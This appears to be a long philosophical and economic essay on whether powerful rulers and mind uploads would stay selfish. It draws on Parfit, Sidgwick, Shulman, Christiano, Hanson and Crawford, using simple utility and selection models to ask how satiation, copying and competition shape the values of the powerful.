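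A person could freeze their present selfish values, as the AI would. Or they could decide that observations should never have changed whom they care about, and rewind their values to an earlier state. A narrowing agent that rewinds to before its first observation cares about everyone again. A person could also accept the losses and keep their inconsistent way of deciding, perhaps because they value not having an alien mind. Wei Dai doesn't say which is right.

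Consistency alone doesn't make anyone altruistic, because a person could freeze a self-interested goal. Suppose Leopold II could have frozen the goal "that Leopold, and anyone copied from Leopold, should prosper". If he were then offered a policy that took 1 unit from one of his copies and gave a million Congolese villagers 1 unit each, he would refuse it before copying himself, and each copy would refuse it afterwards. These choices are consistent, so reflecting on them would give him nothing to correct.

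This goal is no longer indexical, because it refers to Leopold by name rather than as "me". A footman with the same goal would want exactly what the king wants, but the villagers would be no better off. Consistency requires a person's preferences at different times to agree, and they can agree on favouring one man.

A ruler who freezes his values on the day he takes office prevents his time in power from changing them, but if he waits until he has ruled for twenty years, he makes permanent any changes that holding power has already caused.

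Rewinding seems more promising, but it leads to universal concern only because the narrowing agent started with it. Wei Dai chose that starting point to make the example concrete, and real babies probably don't start out caring about everyone. If people are perception-based agents, rewinding would lead back to an infant who wants milk and warmth. One of Wei Dai's readers proposed that a child first learns what a person is, then learns concern for itself and others at different rates, depending on how strongly other people's feelings affect it. On that account, rewinding would erase a person's kindness along with their selfishness.

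A ruler could instead ask what he would choose if he knew everything about his country except which person in it he was. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest average welfare. Suppose a tax raises the ruler's welfare by 1,000 units and lowers that of each of a million subjects by 0.01 units. The subjects lose 10,000 units in total, so he would reject the tax if he didn't know who he was. But a thorough egoist who does know has no reason to care what he would have chosen in ignorance, so the exercise will persuade only a ruler who already wants, at least a little, to be fair.

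Reflection could do more to reduce selfishness if selfishness rests partly on a false belief. Another reader wondered whether people are really selfish, or whether they implicitly assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. If they do assume this, a ruler who fully understood that his prisoners' pain is as real as his own would care about it. This may be true of some people, but many torturers understand their victims' pain very well and use that knowledge to hurt them.

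### Sidgwick and Parfit on self-interest

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick had reached a similar impasse. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found it equally reasonable to pursue one's own happiness and to pursue everyone's, and he had no argument for which should take priority when they conflict. They would never conflict if God ensured that acting virtuously was always in one's own interest, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics by itself could establish that, and he ended the first edition with the word "failure".

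Sidgwick thought some egoists were open to argument. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe has to admit that another person's equal happiness is just as good. But this argument doesn't apply to an egoist who claims only that *he* ought to pursue *his* happiness. He could agree about what would be best for the world and still not be motivated to pursue it. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on the long-term future, also separates understanding from motivation. It asks whether people with power would come to understand what makes the future good, and whether they would be significantly motivated to pursue it.

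Sidgwick pointed out that if an egoist can ask why he should give up his own pleasure for someone else's greater pleasure, someone can equally ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. It isn't obvious why the difference between two people should matter so much more to him than the difference between now and later.

People normally think it rational to care specially about their own future, and assume this is because the future person will be them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used imaginary cases to argue that identity can't be the reason. Moore and Gottlieb outline his argument in *Never forget where you came from*.

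In Parfit's Combined Spectrum thought experiment, surgeons could replace any proportion of a man's body and mind with features of Greta Garbo. He survives if they replace almost nothing, but not if they replace everything. Parfit thought that for cases in the middle, there may be no answer to whether the resulting person is him, even if we knew every fact about the operation.

In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine scans a man on Earth and builds an exact copy of him on Mars. The scan damages his heart, and he will die within days, while the copy will carry on his life. The copy is not him, since the two can talk to each other. Yet Parfit argued that having the copy live on is about as good for the man as ordinary survival. He concluded that what matters is whether a future person will be psychologically connected to the man, through memories, intentions and character, or linked to him by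 overlapping chains of such connections. He called this Relation R.

The psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and many of them weaken over a lifetime. A woman of thirty may share few memories and aims with herself at eighty, so by Parfit's argument she has less reason to favour her older self over strangers. Parfit reported that accepting this view made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about other people.

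Parfit's argument might not make a ruler less selfish. Suppose he gives his present self a weight of 1, his future self 1 and each stranger 0.1. Parfit persuades him to lower the weight of his future self to 0.5. Strangers now count for more relative to his future self, but still only a tenth as much as his present self. He might just empty the treasury sooner. Relation R, which is psychological connectedness and continuity, could also create a new kind of favouritism, because a preference for "people connected to me in this way" is still indexical.

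Other philosophers doubt that self-concern rests on a theory of identity. Mark Johnston argued that people's concern for themselves and their friends is a basic part of human life and doesn't need a deep fact about identity to justify it. Christine Korsgaard argued that people have a practical reason to treat themselves as one person over time, because each has only one body to act with and so must settle on one plan. That reason is much weaker for an upload, who could have one copy study law while another learned the piano.

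The evidence on whether such beliefs change behaviour is mixed. Daniel Bartels and colleagues (2013) found that people who expected to change more over time gave more to charity, including when the researchers had manipulated that expectation. But Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2018) surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monks, who strongly denied that the self continues over time. The monks feared death more than the Hindus, Westerners and lay Buddhists in the study, and were the least willing to shorten their own lives so that someone else could live longer. A philosophical argument about identity therefore can't be relied on to make a selfish ruler generous.

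### Whether uploads would treat their copies as themselves

If minds could be copied, Parfit's thought experiments could happen in practice. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes how a person could become software, either by gradually replacing parts of the brain or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Gradual replacement could leave a single successor, while a scan that doesn't destroy the brain would leave two people who both remember being the original. Either method produces a mind that can then copy itself.

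*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is probably the first systematic treatment of how such copies might behave towards one another. It distinguishes a person's copy-descendants, who will come from them, from their copy-siblings, who came from the same earlier person. Caring about copy-descendants is close to ordinary prudence, but caring about a copy-sibling goes further, because neither copy will experience what happens to the other from now on.

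Philosophers disagree even about descendants. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, a little over a third thought a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, about 35% chose survival and 40% death. About 27% thought people would survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain, and over half thought they would die. These are opinions about imaginary cases, and uploads might think differently. People who believed uploading was fatal would presumably be less likely to try it, so the first uploads would mostly be people who expected to survive.

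For someone who cares about psychological connections, the time since two copies split should matter a lot. Shulman notes that such a person could regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening's drinking. A copy deleted an hour after the split would lose only that hour, but one who had lived separately for twenty years, married and changed her politics would lose twenty years, and she might see the other copy as more like an estranged twin. If each sees a different part of the world, each may come to favour herself as naturally as people do now.

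Motives other than self-interest could also lead copies to cooperate. A soldier who would die for her country could consent to deletion any number of times if other copies remained to continue her projects. Her copies can agree completely even if they think of themselves as separate people. Copies of someone with impartial values would also have little to fight over.

### Copy groups with shared goals

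Shulman argues that even an egoist has reason to make his copies loyal to one another. If A creates B and C and cares equally about them, A will get more of what he wants if B and C also care equally about each other. This is Anna's problem, and it would be worse for a dictator. Suppose he wants "that I rule" and sends copies of himself to govern ten provinces. Each governor shares his ambition and talents and knows all his secrets. He would be much safer if he first edited the preference to something like "that our group rules".

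A selfish ruler would choose this change in values, and it would make him more generous towards the few people who share his memories. He would have no selfish reason to extend that generosity to his subjects.

Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its members could be extremely productive. The group could save one of them in peak condition, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. It could also try thousands of teaching methods on different copies, keep the copies that learned best and delete the rest. Uploads with ordinary self-interested preferences would resist being deleted.

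Saved copies could also keep the group's values stable. Shulman expects copies with different experiences to diverge, and suggests deleting each one after a limited time and restarting from the same saved state. Before using that state, the group could test a copy's loyalty in staged situations and inspect its software directly. Billions of such copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service, with perhaps one for every other resident. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, depending on what the person they were copied from wanted.

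Such a regime would be hard to deter. Shulman imagines a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's people. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, but members of a superorganism could regard the losses as routine because the group would soon replace them.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that copies would go this far. He points out that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, but much less in nations. Copies with different jobs would adapt to their own work, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Repeatedly restarting every copy from one saved state would lose much of this learning. Evolution has also long shaped people to be loyal to their teams, so Hanson suspects that pushing loyalty much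 further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, including when those lives will end. Anna could likewise sign a contract before the split that obliges whichever copy gets the choice to give, with a penalty of more than 1 unit for taking. Both copies would then do what she wanted, and she wouldn't have to change her preferences. So copying would not necessarily force egoists to rewrite themselves.

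But contracts need someone to enforce them, and no court can overrule an absolute ruler. His copies could break any agreement if they were strong enough. He might hand enforcement to an AI that none of them could control, but then he would no longer hold all the power. Hanson's alternative therefore suits uploads who live under a government better than uploads who rule. The drawbacks he lists would also matter less to a group without rivals, since it could survive being inefficient.

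Saved copies could show whether a ruler's values changed after she took power or were there all along, which biographers cannot settle. If someone stored a copy of herself on the day before she took power, others could later run that copy and ask what it wanted. They could also put one copy in office, keep an identical one out of it, and compare the two after ten years. Because both copies started with the same values, the selection of a certain kind of person for office could not explain any difference between them.

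She could even arrange for the stored copy to replace her if her values got worse. But after ten years in office she might no longer want to be replaced, and she would control the computers. The arrangement would work only if, before taking office, she had given someone else the power to carry it out.

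## What self-interested people do with more than they can use

A ruler who stays as selfish as he was on the day he took power might still leave other people well off, because he could run out of things to want for himself. A tenth palace would please him less than the first. If he owns far more than he could ever enjoy and cares even slightly about anyone else, that slight concern may determine what he does with the rest. He would then behave much more generously than a poorer man with the same values.

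The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A preference is satiable if, past a certain point, more resources do little or nothing to satisfy it further, as with hunger after a full dinner. Bostrom considers the possibility that the morally best use of the universe is to turn it into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. That would probably kill everyone, since human brains don't produce pleasure efficiently. He suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people's own needs. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, so the project would lose almost nothing, and people could flourish for billions of years.

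Bostrom also thinks rival AI developers could find it easier to agree to share their gains if their wants have a limit. Someone who would be satisfied with one galaxy has little reason to risk it for a one-in-ten chance of owning a hundred. But *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, notes that extra resources may be worth more to people in the future, for instance if they can buy longer lives rather than entertainment nobody has time for.

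Developers who haven't yet won have a selfish reason to share, because they might lose, but a ruler who has already won doesn't have that reason. He could leave whatever he can't use idle, so the argument that he would share it holds only if he cares about other people at least a little.

### Three rulers with the same concern for others

Suppose a ruler has *W* units of resources, uses *c* of them himself and gives the rest to others. He puts a weight *a* on other people and 1 − *a* on himself. If each extra unit pleases him less than the last, while he values what others get in full proportion to its amount, his satisfaction might be

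*U* = (1 − *a*) ln *c* + *a*(*W* − *c*).

When he has kept *c* units, keeping one more adds (1 − *a*)/*c*, and giving one away adds *a*. He therefore stops keeping units at *c* = (1 − *a*)/*a*. If *a* is 1%, he keeps 99 units out of a million and gives away the other 99.99%.

Suppose his concern for others is also logarithmic, so that he is pleased to see the poor fed but cares much less about making them rich. The last term becomes *a* ln(*W* − *c*), and he keeps the fraction 1 − *a*, or 99%. If instead his self-interest is linear, each unit he keeps is worth 0.99 to him and each unit he gives away is worth at most 0.01, so he keeps everything.

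The table shows how much of a million units each ruler keeps. The last column is for a ruler who has lost nine tenths of his concern for others, perhaps because of his time in power.

| Self-interest | Concern for others | Keeps if *a* is 1% | Keeps if *a* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | 99 | 999 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 990,000 | 999,000 |
| Linear | Linear | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

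In the top row, the ruler's loss of concern takes 900 units from others out of nearly a million, which they would hardly notice. In the middle row it takes 9,000 of their 10,000 units, and in the bottom row they had nothing to lose. So how much a ruler's fading sympathy harms others depends heavily on the shape of his preferences. Power could do far more damage by giving him a taste for something he can never have enough of, because that could move him from the top row to the bottom one even if *a* stayed the same.

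In one intermediate case, the ruler's self-interest is logarithmic and he values others' resources by their square root. With *a* at 1%, he keeps about 18% of a million units but only 0.02% of a trillion. As resources grow, nearly all of them go to the preference whose returns diminish most slowly.

In the top row, a weight of 1% means nothing until we say what a unit is. The ruler stops at 99 meals if a unit is a meal, and at 99 planets if it is a planet. Researchers therefore couldn't predict what someone would do with a galaxy from how generous he is with small sums in a laboratory.

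Keeping 99% may also be less harmful than it sounds. If AI made the economy a million times larger, the remaining 1% would be 10,000 times what the whole world produces now. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar point about people with easily satiable values, who could get nearly everything they want from a small fraction of all resources. But people may also want freedoms that take few resources to grant, such as criticising their ruler or leaving the country, and he could refuse these however rich he made them.

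### Wants that don't run out

One insatiable want is enough to use up everything a person has. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone with a satiable want for oxygen and an insatiable want to improve the world. That person stops caring about more oxygen almost at once but will never have enough to satisfy both wants. The page is mainly about whether an AI would ever leave people alone, but the same reasoning applies to a ruler with modest tastes and one unlimited ambition.

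*Convergence and Compromise* examines the same argument for a future in which decision-makers are millions or even billions of times richer than people today. It agrees that most resources would probably go to the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns, but doubts that these would be altruistic. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies just to own them, or want ever more shrines to himself even knowing they benefit nobody.

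Copying could make even ordinary comforts insatiable. A single person has only so many hours in which to enjoy things, but an upload could use extra resources to run more copies. Suppose each copy's welfare is the natural logarithm of what it receives, so that a life on one unit is barely worth living. With *C* units and *n* copies, their total welfare is

*n* ln(*C*/*n*),

which is largest when each copy gets about 2.7 units. The total is then *C*/2.7, so twice the resources support twice as many copies and produce twice the welfare. A ruler who counts every copy's welfare as his own therefore has linear self-interest, although no copy wants much. With *a* at 1%, a unit spent on copies is worth about 0.36 to him and a unit spent on others 0.01, so he keeps everything. If he regards his copies as other people, this doesn't happen, and his own wants run out as before.

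Rivalry has a similar effect. If two rulers each want the larger monument, neither can ever build one that is large enough. This want might fade in someone who ruled alone, though he could still compete with past rulers. Leopold II, who had many other kings to impress, put much of his Congo fortune into grand buildings in Belgium and villas on the Riviera. Spending on armies can also grow without limit while a ruler has enemies, but that is a response to danger and should stop once he is secure.

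Ideological projects are probably the most serious problem for the satiation argument. Stalin's personal wants were modest by the standards of absolute rulers, and he could satisfy them with a tiny part of what the Soviet Union produced. As the argument predicts, he spent the rest on other things he cared about: rapid industrialisation, collective farms and the secret police.

People today mostly behave like the ruler in the middle row. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) observes that people who learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others very rarely move money from their idiosyncratic goals to shared ones. They seem to set aside a fixed share for good causes regardless of how much good it would do, as someone with two logarithmic preferences would. Billionaires fit this pattern reasonably well, since *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that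 their giving equals about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. However, most of them still have rivals, heirs and companies they want to control, so they may still want more for themselves.

Linear preferences may also be more common among altruists than among other people, at least today. *Convergence and Compromise* gives a rough guess that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences is ten times their share of the population. If one person in a hundred were altruistic, one in ten of those with linear preferences would be, and the other nine would want unlimited amounts of something else. The essay predicts that a larger share of resources will go to altruistic ends in future, but says the argument doesn't show that most will. That seems right for a society with many owners, but an average share is little help in predicting what a single ruler would do,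 because that depends on what that one person wants in unlimited amounts.

### Who receives what the ruler can't use

Even a ruler in the top row might not give his surplus to the people he rules. "Others" could mean his family, the members of his church or animals he is fond of. With advanced technology, he could also create new beings and prefer them to existing people.

This is a danger even if the person in power is perfectly impartial. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds might benefit much more than humans from the same resources. They could then have stronger moral claims to scarce resources, which would reduce what humans could defensibly claim.

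Suppose resources are measured in comfortable incomes, and an existing person's welfare is the logarithm of what they receive. An impartial ruler stops giving to that person when the next unit would produce more welfare if spent on new minds. Each existing person gets 100 comfortable incomes if a unit spent on new minds produces 0.01 units of welfare, but only a tenth of one if it produces 10. The ruler might give away 99.99% of what he owns in either case, so the size of his gift doesn't show how well existing people live. They would probably do better under a ruler who was less impartial and especially fond of human beings.

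The same arithmetic applies to ill will. If the ruler's 1% concern for others were instead a 1% wish to see heretics suffer, he would still use 99 units himself but would spend the other 999,901 on punishing them. While he was poor or had to fight for his position, this wish might have shown only in an occasional cruel remark.

A ruler who cares more about helping people than hurting them could still spend his surplus on harm. Suppose he gives helping a weight of 1% and hurting a weight of 0.1%, and the value he places on each grows in proportion to its amount. If a unit of resources has twenty times as much effect when spent on harm as on help, then spending it on harm is worth twice as much to him, so he spends the whole surplus that way. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the possibility that some bad things take far fewer resources to produce than any good things that could make up for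 them.

Malice may often have a limit. A ruler who wants revenge on a hundred rivals will eventually run out of rivals, unless he can upload their minds and keep punishing copies of them. If he believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer forever, his desire to punish has no such limit. How important malice is depends on how common the unlimited kind is among people who gain absolute power, and the ratings of strongmen's personalities don't measure that.

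### One rich owner and many

How much people give also depends on how many of them hold the wealth. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Everyone's welfare is logarithmic in their income.

No noble gives the peasants anything voluntarily. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times as much about himself as about that peasant, so giving the coin away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. Yet he would vote for a tax on all nobles, because for each coin he paid, the peasants would receive a thousand, which is worth ten times as much to him as the coin he loses. Helping the peasants is a moral public good, something many people want for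 moral reasons but none will pay for alone.

If a peasant earns 1 coin and a noble 10,000, the kingdom's total income is 11 million. The nobles would like to tax themselves until each class had about half, which is 5,500 coins for each noble and 5.5 for each peasant. A king who owned everything and had the same preferences would also give half to the peasants, because he would care as much about himself as about all of them together. He wouldn't need anybody to join him. So the peasants do as well under this king as under nobles who tax themselves, and much better than under nobles who act separately.

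Christiano doubts that people's generosity works this way. If people cared enough about strangers to make small donations worthwhile purely for their effects, they would become radically more altruistic after gaining great power. Instead, people seem to give modest amounts to causes such as ending poverty for much the same reason that they chip in for a local park. Someone who gives to do his share can easily tell what is expected when his neighbours give too, but a ruler who owns everything has no neighbours to compare himself with. He might conclude that his share is everything, or that it is nothing.

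Forethought works through an example in which one owner does much worse than many. Each person wants basic goods for themselves, simulations of themselves, and a shared good that everybody values, such as flourishing new civilisations. If they spend *x* dollars on basics and *y* on simulations, and the total spent on the shared good is *g*, their satisfaction is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

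They value a dollar spent on simulations of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. The table shows how they would spend $100 trillion.

| Owners | Basics | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | All the rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

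When 10 billion people agree to contribute a dollar each to a shared good, it receives 10 billion dollars. That is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. The ruler has the same preferences as everyone else, but he has nobody to join with, so his dollar adds only one dollar. Owners who want different things can also trade with one another, which someone who owns everything doesn't need to do.

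The ranking again depends on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose each person wants one unit for themselves and has no personal use for more. A ruler who owned a million units would spend 999,999 on the shared good. If 500,000 people owned those units instead, and cared about the shared good only a millionth as much as about their own unit, each would keep one unit first, leaving 500,000 for the shared good, even if they acted together. If everyone gives a fixed fraction of what they own, regardless of what it buys, the number of owners makes no difference.

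Many owners also have to find a way to act together. Forethought thinks governments that can tax people are the best way to do this, because each person would like everyone else to pay, and voluntary contracts are fragile. An agreement that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses, and one that needs 90% of people to sign lets each person hope that enough others will.

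Uploads could free-ride in a new way, by editing themselves to stop caring about the shared good. Nobody designing a contract would then expect them to pay, and if others funded the good anyway, it would exist as their earlier selves had wanted. But if everyone did this, nobody would be left to fund it. A sole ruler has no such reason to edit away his concern for others, because nobody else would pay in his place.

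A sole ruler might even be able to cooperate with people he will never meet. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, will decide. If the ruler funds something they all value, he should expect many of them to do the same. Suppose he values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and ten million distant rulers are each one percentage point more likely to fund the shared good if he does. He should then expect his contribution to be accompanied by about 100,000 more elsewhere, so funding the shared good is the better choice for him.

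Forethought suggests that this could lead even a world dictator to fund shared goods. The arrangement needs no contract, and he can't free-ride, because if he keeps his money he should expect the other rulers to keep theirs. But he would have to believe that these rulers exist and that their decisions resemble his. He would also have to accept evidential decision theory or something like it, because under causal decision theory he would keep his money.

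## Whether competition favours selfish or patient values

Even if no individual's values ever changed, the values of the powerful could shift over the centuries, because people with some values may gain wealth, followers and descendants faster than people with different values. Many people expect this selection effect to favour the selfish, because they think anyone who stops to help others will fall behind.

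Paul Christiano argued the opposite in 2013, in an essay called "Why might the future be good?" His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever people want the distant future to contain, they need resources to bring it about. Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would be foolish to start making people happy straight away while he took everything else, so she gathers resources as hard as he does.
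2. Competition therefore doesn't distinguish between them by what they finally want. It distinguishes between people who care about the distant future and people who would rather have things now.
3. Those who care most about the future save more, may have more children as a way of influencing it, and use their political influence on institutions that will last.
4. Over a thousand years or so, their values come to dominate. Most people's wants for themselves concern the near term, so these wants lose influence.

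Christiano concluded that preferences about "what happens to me" will eventually die off, at least if "me" has a narrow meaning. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

### How quickly the patient get ahead

Suppose two groups earn the same return on their wealth, but one spends 3% of its wealth a year and the other, more patient group spends 1%. Whatever the return is, the patient group's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster. After *t* years, the ratio of its wealth to the other group's has grown by a factor of *e*^(0.02*t*). The table shows what happens if the patient group starts with 1% of all wealth.

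| Years | Growth in relative wealth | Patient group's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2-fold | 1.2% |
| 100 | 7.4-fold | 6.9% |
| 230 | 99-fold | 50% |
| 500 | 22,000-fold | over 99% |

Patient families don't own the world, though they have had many 500-year periods in which to acquire it. One of the two reasons Christiano gives is that animals, including people, mostly follow short-range drives such as hunger and lust rather than working backwards from a distant outcome they want. The creatures that spread are therefore the ones whose drives happen to make them multiply. Similarly, a company that values growth for its own sake grows more easily than one that has to keep reasoning its way to growth as a means to something else.

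The other reason is that values aren't inherited reliably. Children may not share their parents' values, and a foundation has to hire new staff, who gradually pull its aims back towards those of the typical applicant. In the example, the patient group's relative wealth grows about 65% in a 25-year generation. If more than about 39% of its wealth then passes to heirs who spend like everybody else, the group's share shrinks.

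Biologists and economists have tried to work out how much patience natural selection would produce under these conditions. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a gene that makes parents sacrifice for their children spreads only if the children benefit at least twice as much as the parents lose. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated that evolved preferences should produce a long-term interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, contrasted this with asexual creatures, which selection should make as patient as possible because their descendants inherit all of their genes. In a follow-up message, *Re: Evolved Preferences*, he added that selection may favour even more impatience in ideas than in genes if an idea has only a 10% chance of surviving in whoever benefits from today's sacrifice.

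AI systems and uploads could remove both distortions. A machine can plan backwards from a distant goal. It can also copy itself exactly, checking each copy against others for errors, so its successors would share its values. Christiano considered control over the next generation's values perhaps the most fundamental change machine intelligence would bring.

Human owners could also become better at sticking to their plans. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes an economy in which machines do all the work. Today, extra machines become less useful when there are too few workers to run them, so the wealthy can't keep getting further ahead just by saving. Full automation would remove that limit. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved most, took the right amount of risk and committed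 themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Heirs who overspend have always been one check on family fortunes, but trusts that control spending, or owners who never die, could remove it.

Governments could stop this kind of selection. Trammell suggests a minimum spending rate, like the 5% a year that American law requires of charitable foundations. If everyone in the example had to spend 3%, the patient group would stay at 1% for ever.

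Robin Hanson finds it puzzling that competition hasn't already produced more patience. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he points out that returns on investment have long exceeded economic growth, so a nation, religion or firm with a long view could have bought influence over the future cheaply. He prefers the explanation that cultures haven't yet learned to trust people with long-term plans, which tend to go badly or give somebody a chance to steal. He expects this to change, and in *Long Views Are Coming* he predicts that if competition lasts long enough, organisations that can plan over long periods will dominate, though he warns that even immortals might put the short run first.

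### Patient people who aren't kind

If Christiano is right about patience, the people who hold power in the distant future will be patient, but they could still care only about themselves. Suppose the patient 1% in the example is half altruists and half egoists, all equally rich, and each spends 1% of their wealth a year. After 500 years they own almost everything, and the altruists still have exactly half of the group's wealth. If the group had started with ten egoists for each altruist, the egoists would end up with ten times as much wealth as the altruists.

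Few egoists today have reason to save for the year 2500, but an upload who doesn't age could expect to enjoy the money herself. Her indexical preference "that I do well" covers her whole future, however long that is. Christiano's prediction that self-concern will fade is most plausible for people who die, or who don't regard their later selves or copies as themselves.

In a 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel argued that a few people who never tire of accumulating would be enough to shape the whole economy, because their part of it would grow fastest. Imas doubted that people usually want wealth for its own sake. He said they want comfort and then admiration, and that past industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel replied that they did so because they were going to die. Trammell thought that people with unlimited wants already exist, such as someone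 who would like to fill the universe with monuments to himself, or a utilitarian who would like to fill it with happy beings. Either would go on saving long after other people had enough. Imas granted that his point about ordinary preferences didn't rule out a few exceptions becoming dominant.

Christiano gives some reasons to think that people's long-term wishes are kinder than their everyday ones. People reason more high-mindedly about the far future, even if nobody will hold them to it. Most say they would want to reflect before fixing anything permanently, and few want a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guesses that a future built on everybody's long-term wishes would be worse than one built on his own by perhaps a factor of ten, but probably not a thousand. He admits that his impressions come mainly from academics and intellectuals. People also give up nothing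 by holding high-minded wishes about the year 3000, so those wishes may be a poor guide to what they would do if they actually controlled it.

He also thinks that special concern for one's nation or species is only a modest distortion of concern for everyone. That may be true if every group has somebody powerful who favours it, but it was not true for the Congolese under Leopold II. Any special concern he had for Belgians did not protect the Congolese.

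The most detailed reply to Christiano concentrates on patient people with terrible values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists also care strongly about the future. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation,

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which its values spread and *f̄* is the average rate. A group grows if its values spread faster than average. Suppose people who care about the long run and roughly share Christiano's values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at 1. After ten units of time, they make up about 60% of the population.

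Now suppose that 0.2% of the population are fanatics, whose values spread at a rate of 1.8. Christiano's allies rise to just over 20% of the population and then decline, because the fanatics outgrow them too. By time 15, the fanatics make up about 94% of the population.

Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to keep up such a lead for ever. Fanaticism tends to spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval and then burn out. In another of Crawford's examples, Christiano's allies start at 5% and grow steadily at 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each and take turns growing at 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than Christiano's allies, but each averages only 0.92, so the allies win. Nobody knows the real rates, so the model doesn't show who will win, and Crawford concludes only that we shouldn't be confident either way.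 Hanson's work gives some reason to worry about fanatics, though, because he names religious and ideological recruitment as one of the few areas in which human groups already make sacrifices for the long run.

Crawford also doubts that caring about the future is much of an advantage. Thoughtful altruists know how uncertain they are about facts and values, so they may hesitate to act drastically, while a politician who never thinks beyond the next election can change institutions for generations. This objection seems weaker against the savings argument, because a cautious altruist can still spend 1% a year, and someone else's rash decision, however large, doesn't compound in the same way. The objection is much stronger where one bold act can settle who rules.

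Competition selects for caution about risk as well as patience. Hanson's 1997 essay cites a finding by Lawrence Blume and David Easley that markets favour investors who value wealth logarithmically, which makes them careful with risk. This puts altruists who think that twice the resources would do twice the good at a disadvantage. Suppose that once a year an investor can stake any part of her wealth on a coin toss, getting back three times the stake or nothing. Staking everything multiplies her expected wealth by 1.5 each time, so such an altruist would do so. But after ten tosses, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left. An investor who stakes a quarter of her wealth each time would typically be about 80% richer. Altruists could reduce the problem by making separate bets and sharing the proceeds, but only if they trusted one another.

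Kindness can also be an advantage for reasons unrelated to patience. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes a model by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth in which two people benefit from each other's effort, and altruistic preferences survive selection. An altruist works harder for a partner, who may then work harder in return. A ruler who doesn't need anyone else's effort would not benefit from altruism in this way.

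### Whether altruists ever get to spend

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) makes the bleaker prediction that selection will lead our distant descendants, biological or artificial, to simply want more descendants and to know that they do. People now have a jumble of desires that helped their ancestors reproduce. A creature that directly understood reproduction as its goal could pursue it better in changing environments.

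On this view, altruism that leaves people with fewer descendants will decline. If someone builds a useful bridge and has fewer successors as a result, fewer people will build bridges in future. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later.

Christiano's altruist can respond by putting off building bridges until the competition ends. Until then, she can behave just like someone who wants only to multiply, so selection can't favour one over the other. But in the meantime she helps the people around her no more than a miser would, and if the competition never ends, she never does any good.

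Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that competition between civilisations spreading through space would end, and that altruists would lose almost nothing by waiting until it did. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start at the same time, the Locusts, who want only to expand, and the Eudaimonians, who want to create happy lives. The Eudaimonians expand nearly as fast as they can and start creating those lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies they can. Both civilisations send out probes that build more probes. The Eudaimonian probes must also carry instructions for what to do when expansion ends, which might add a billionth to their data and slow them down by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the delays that chance would cause.

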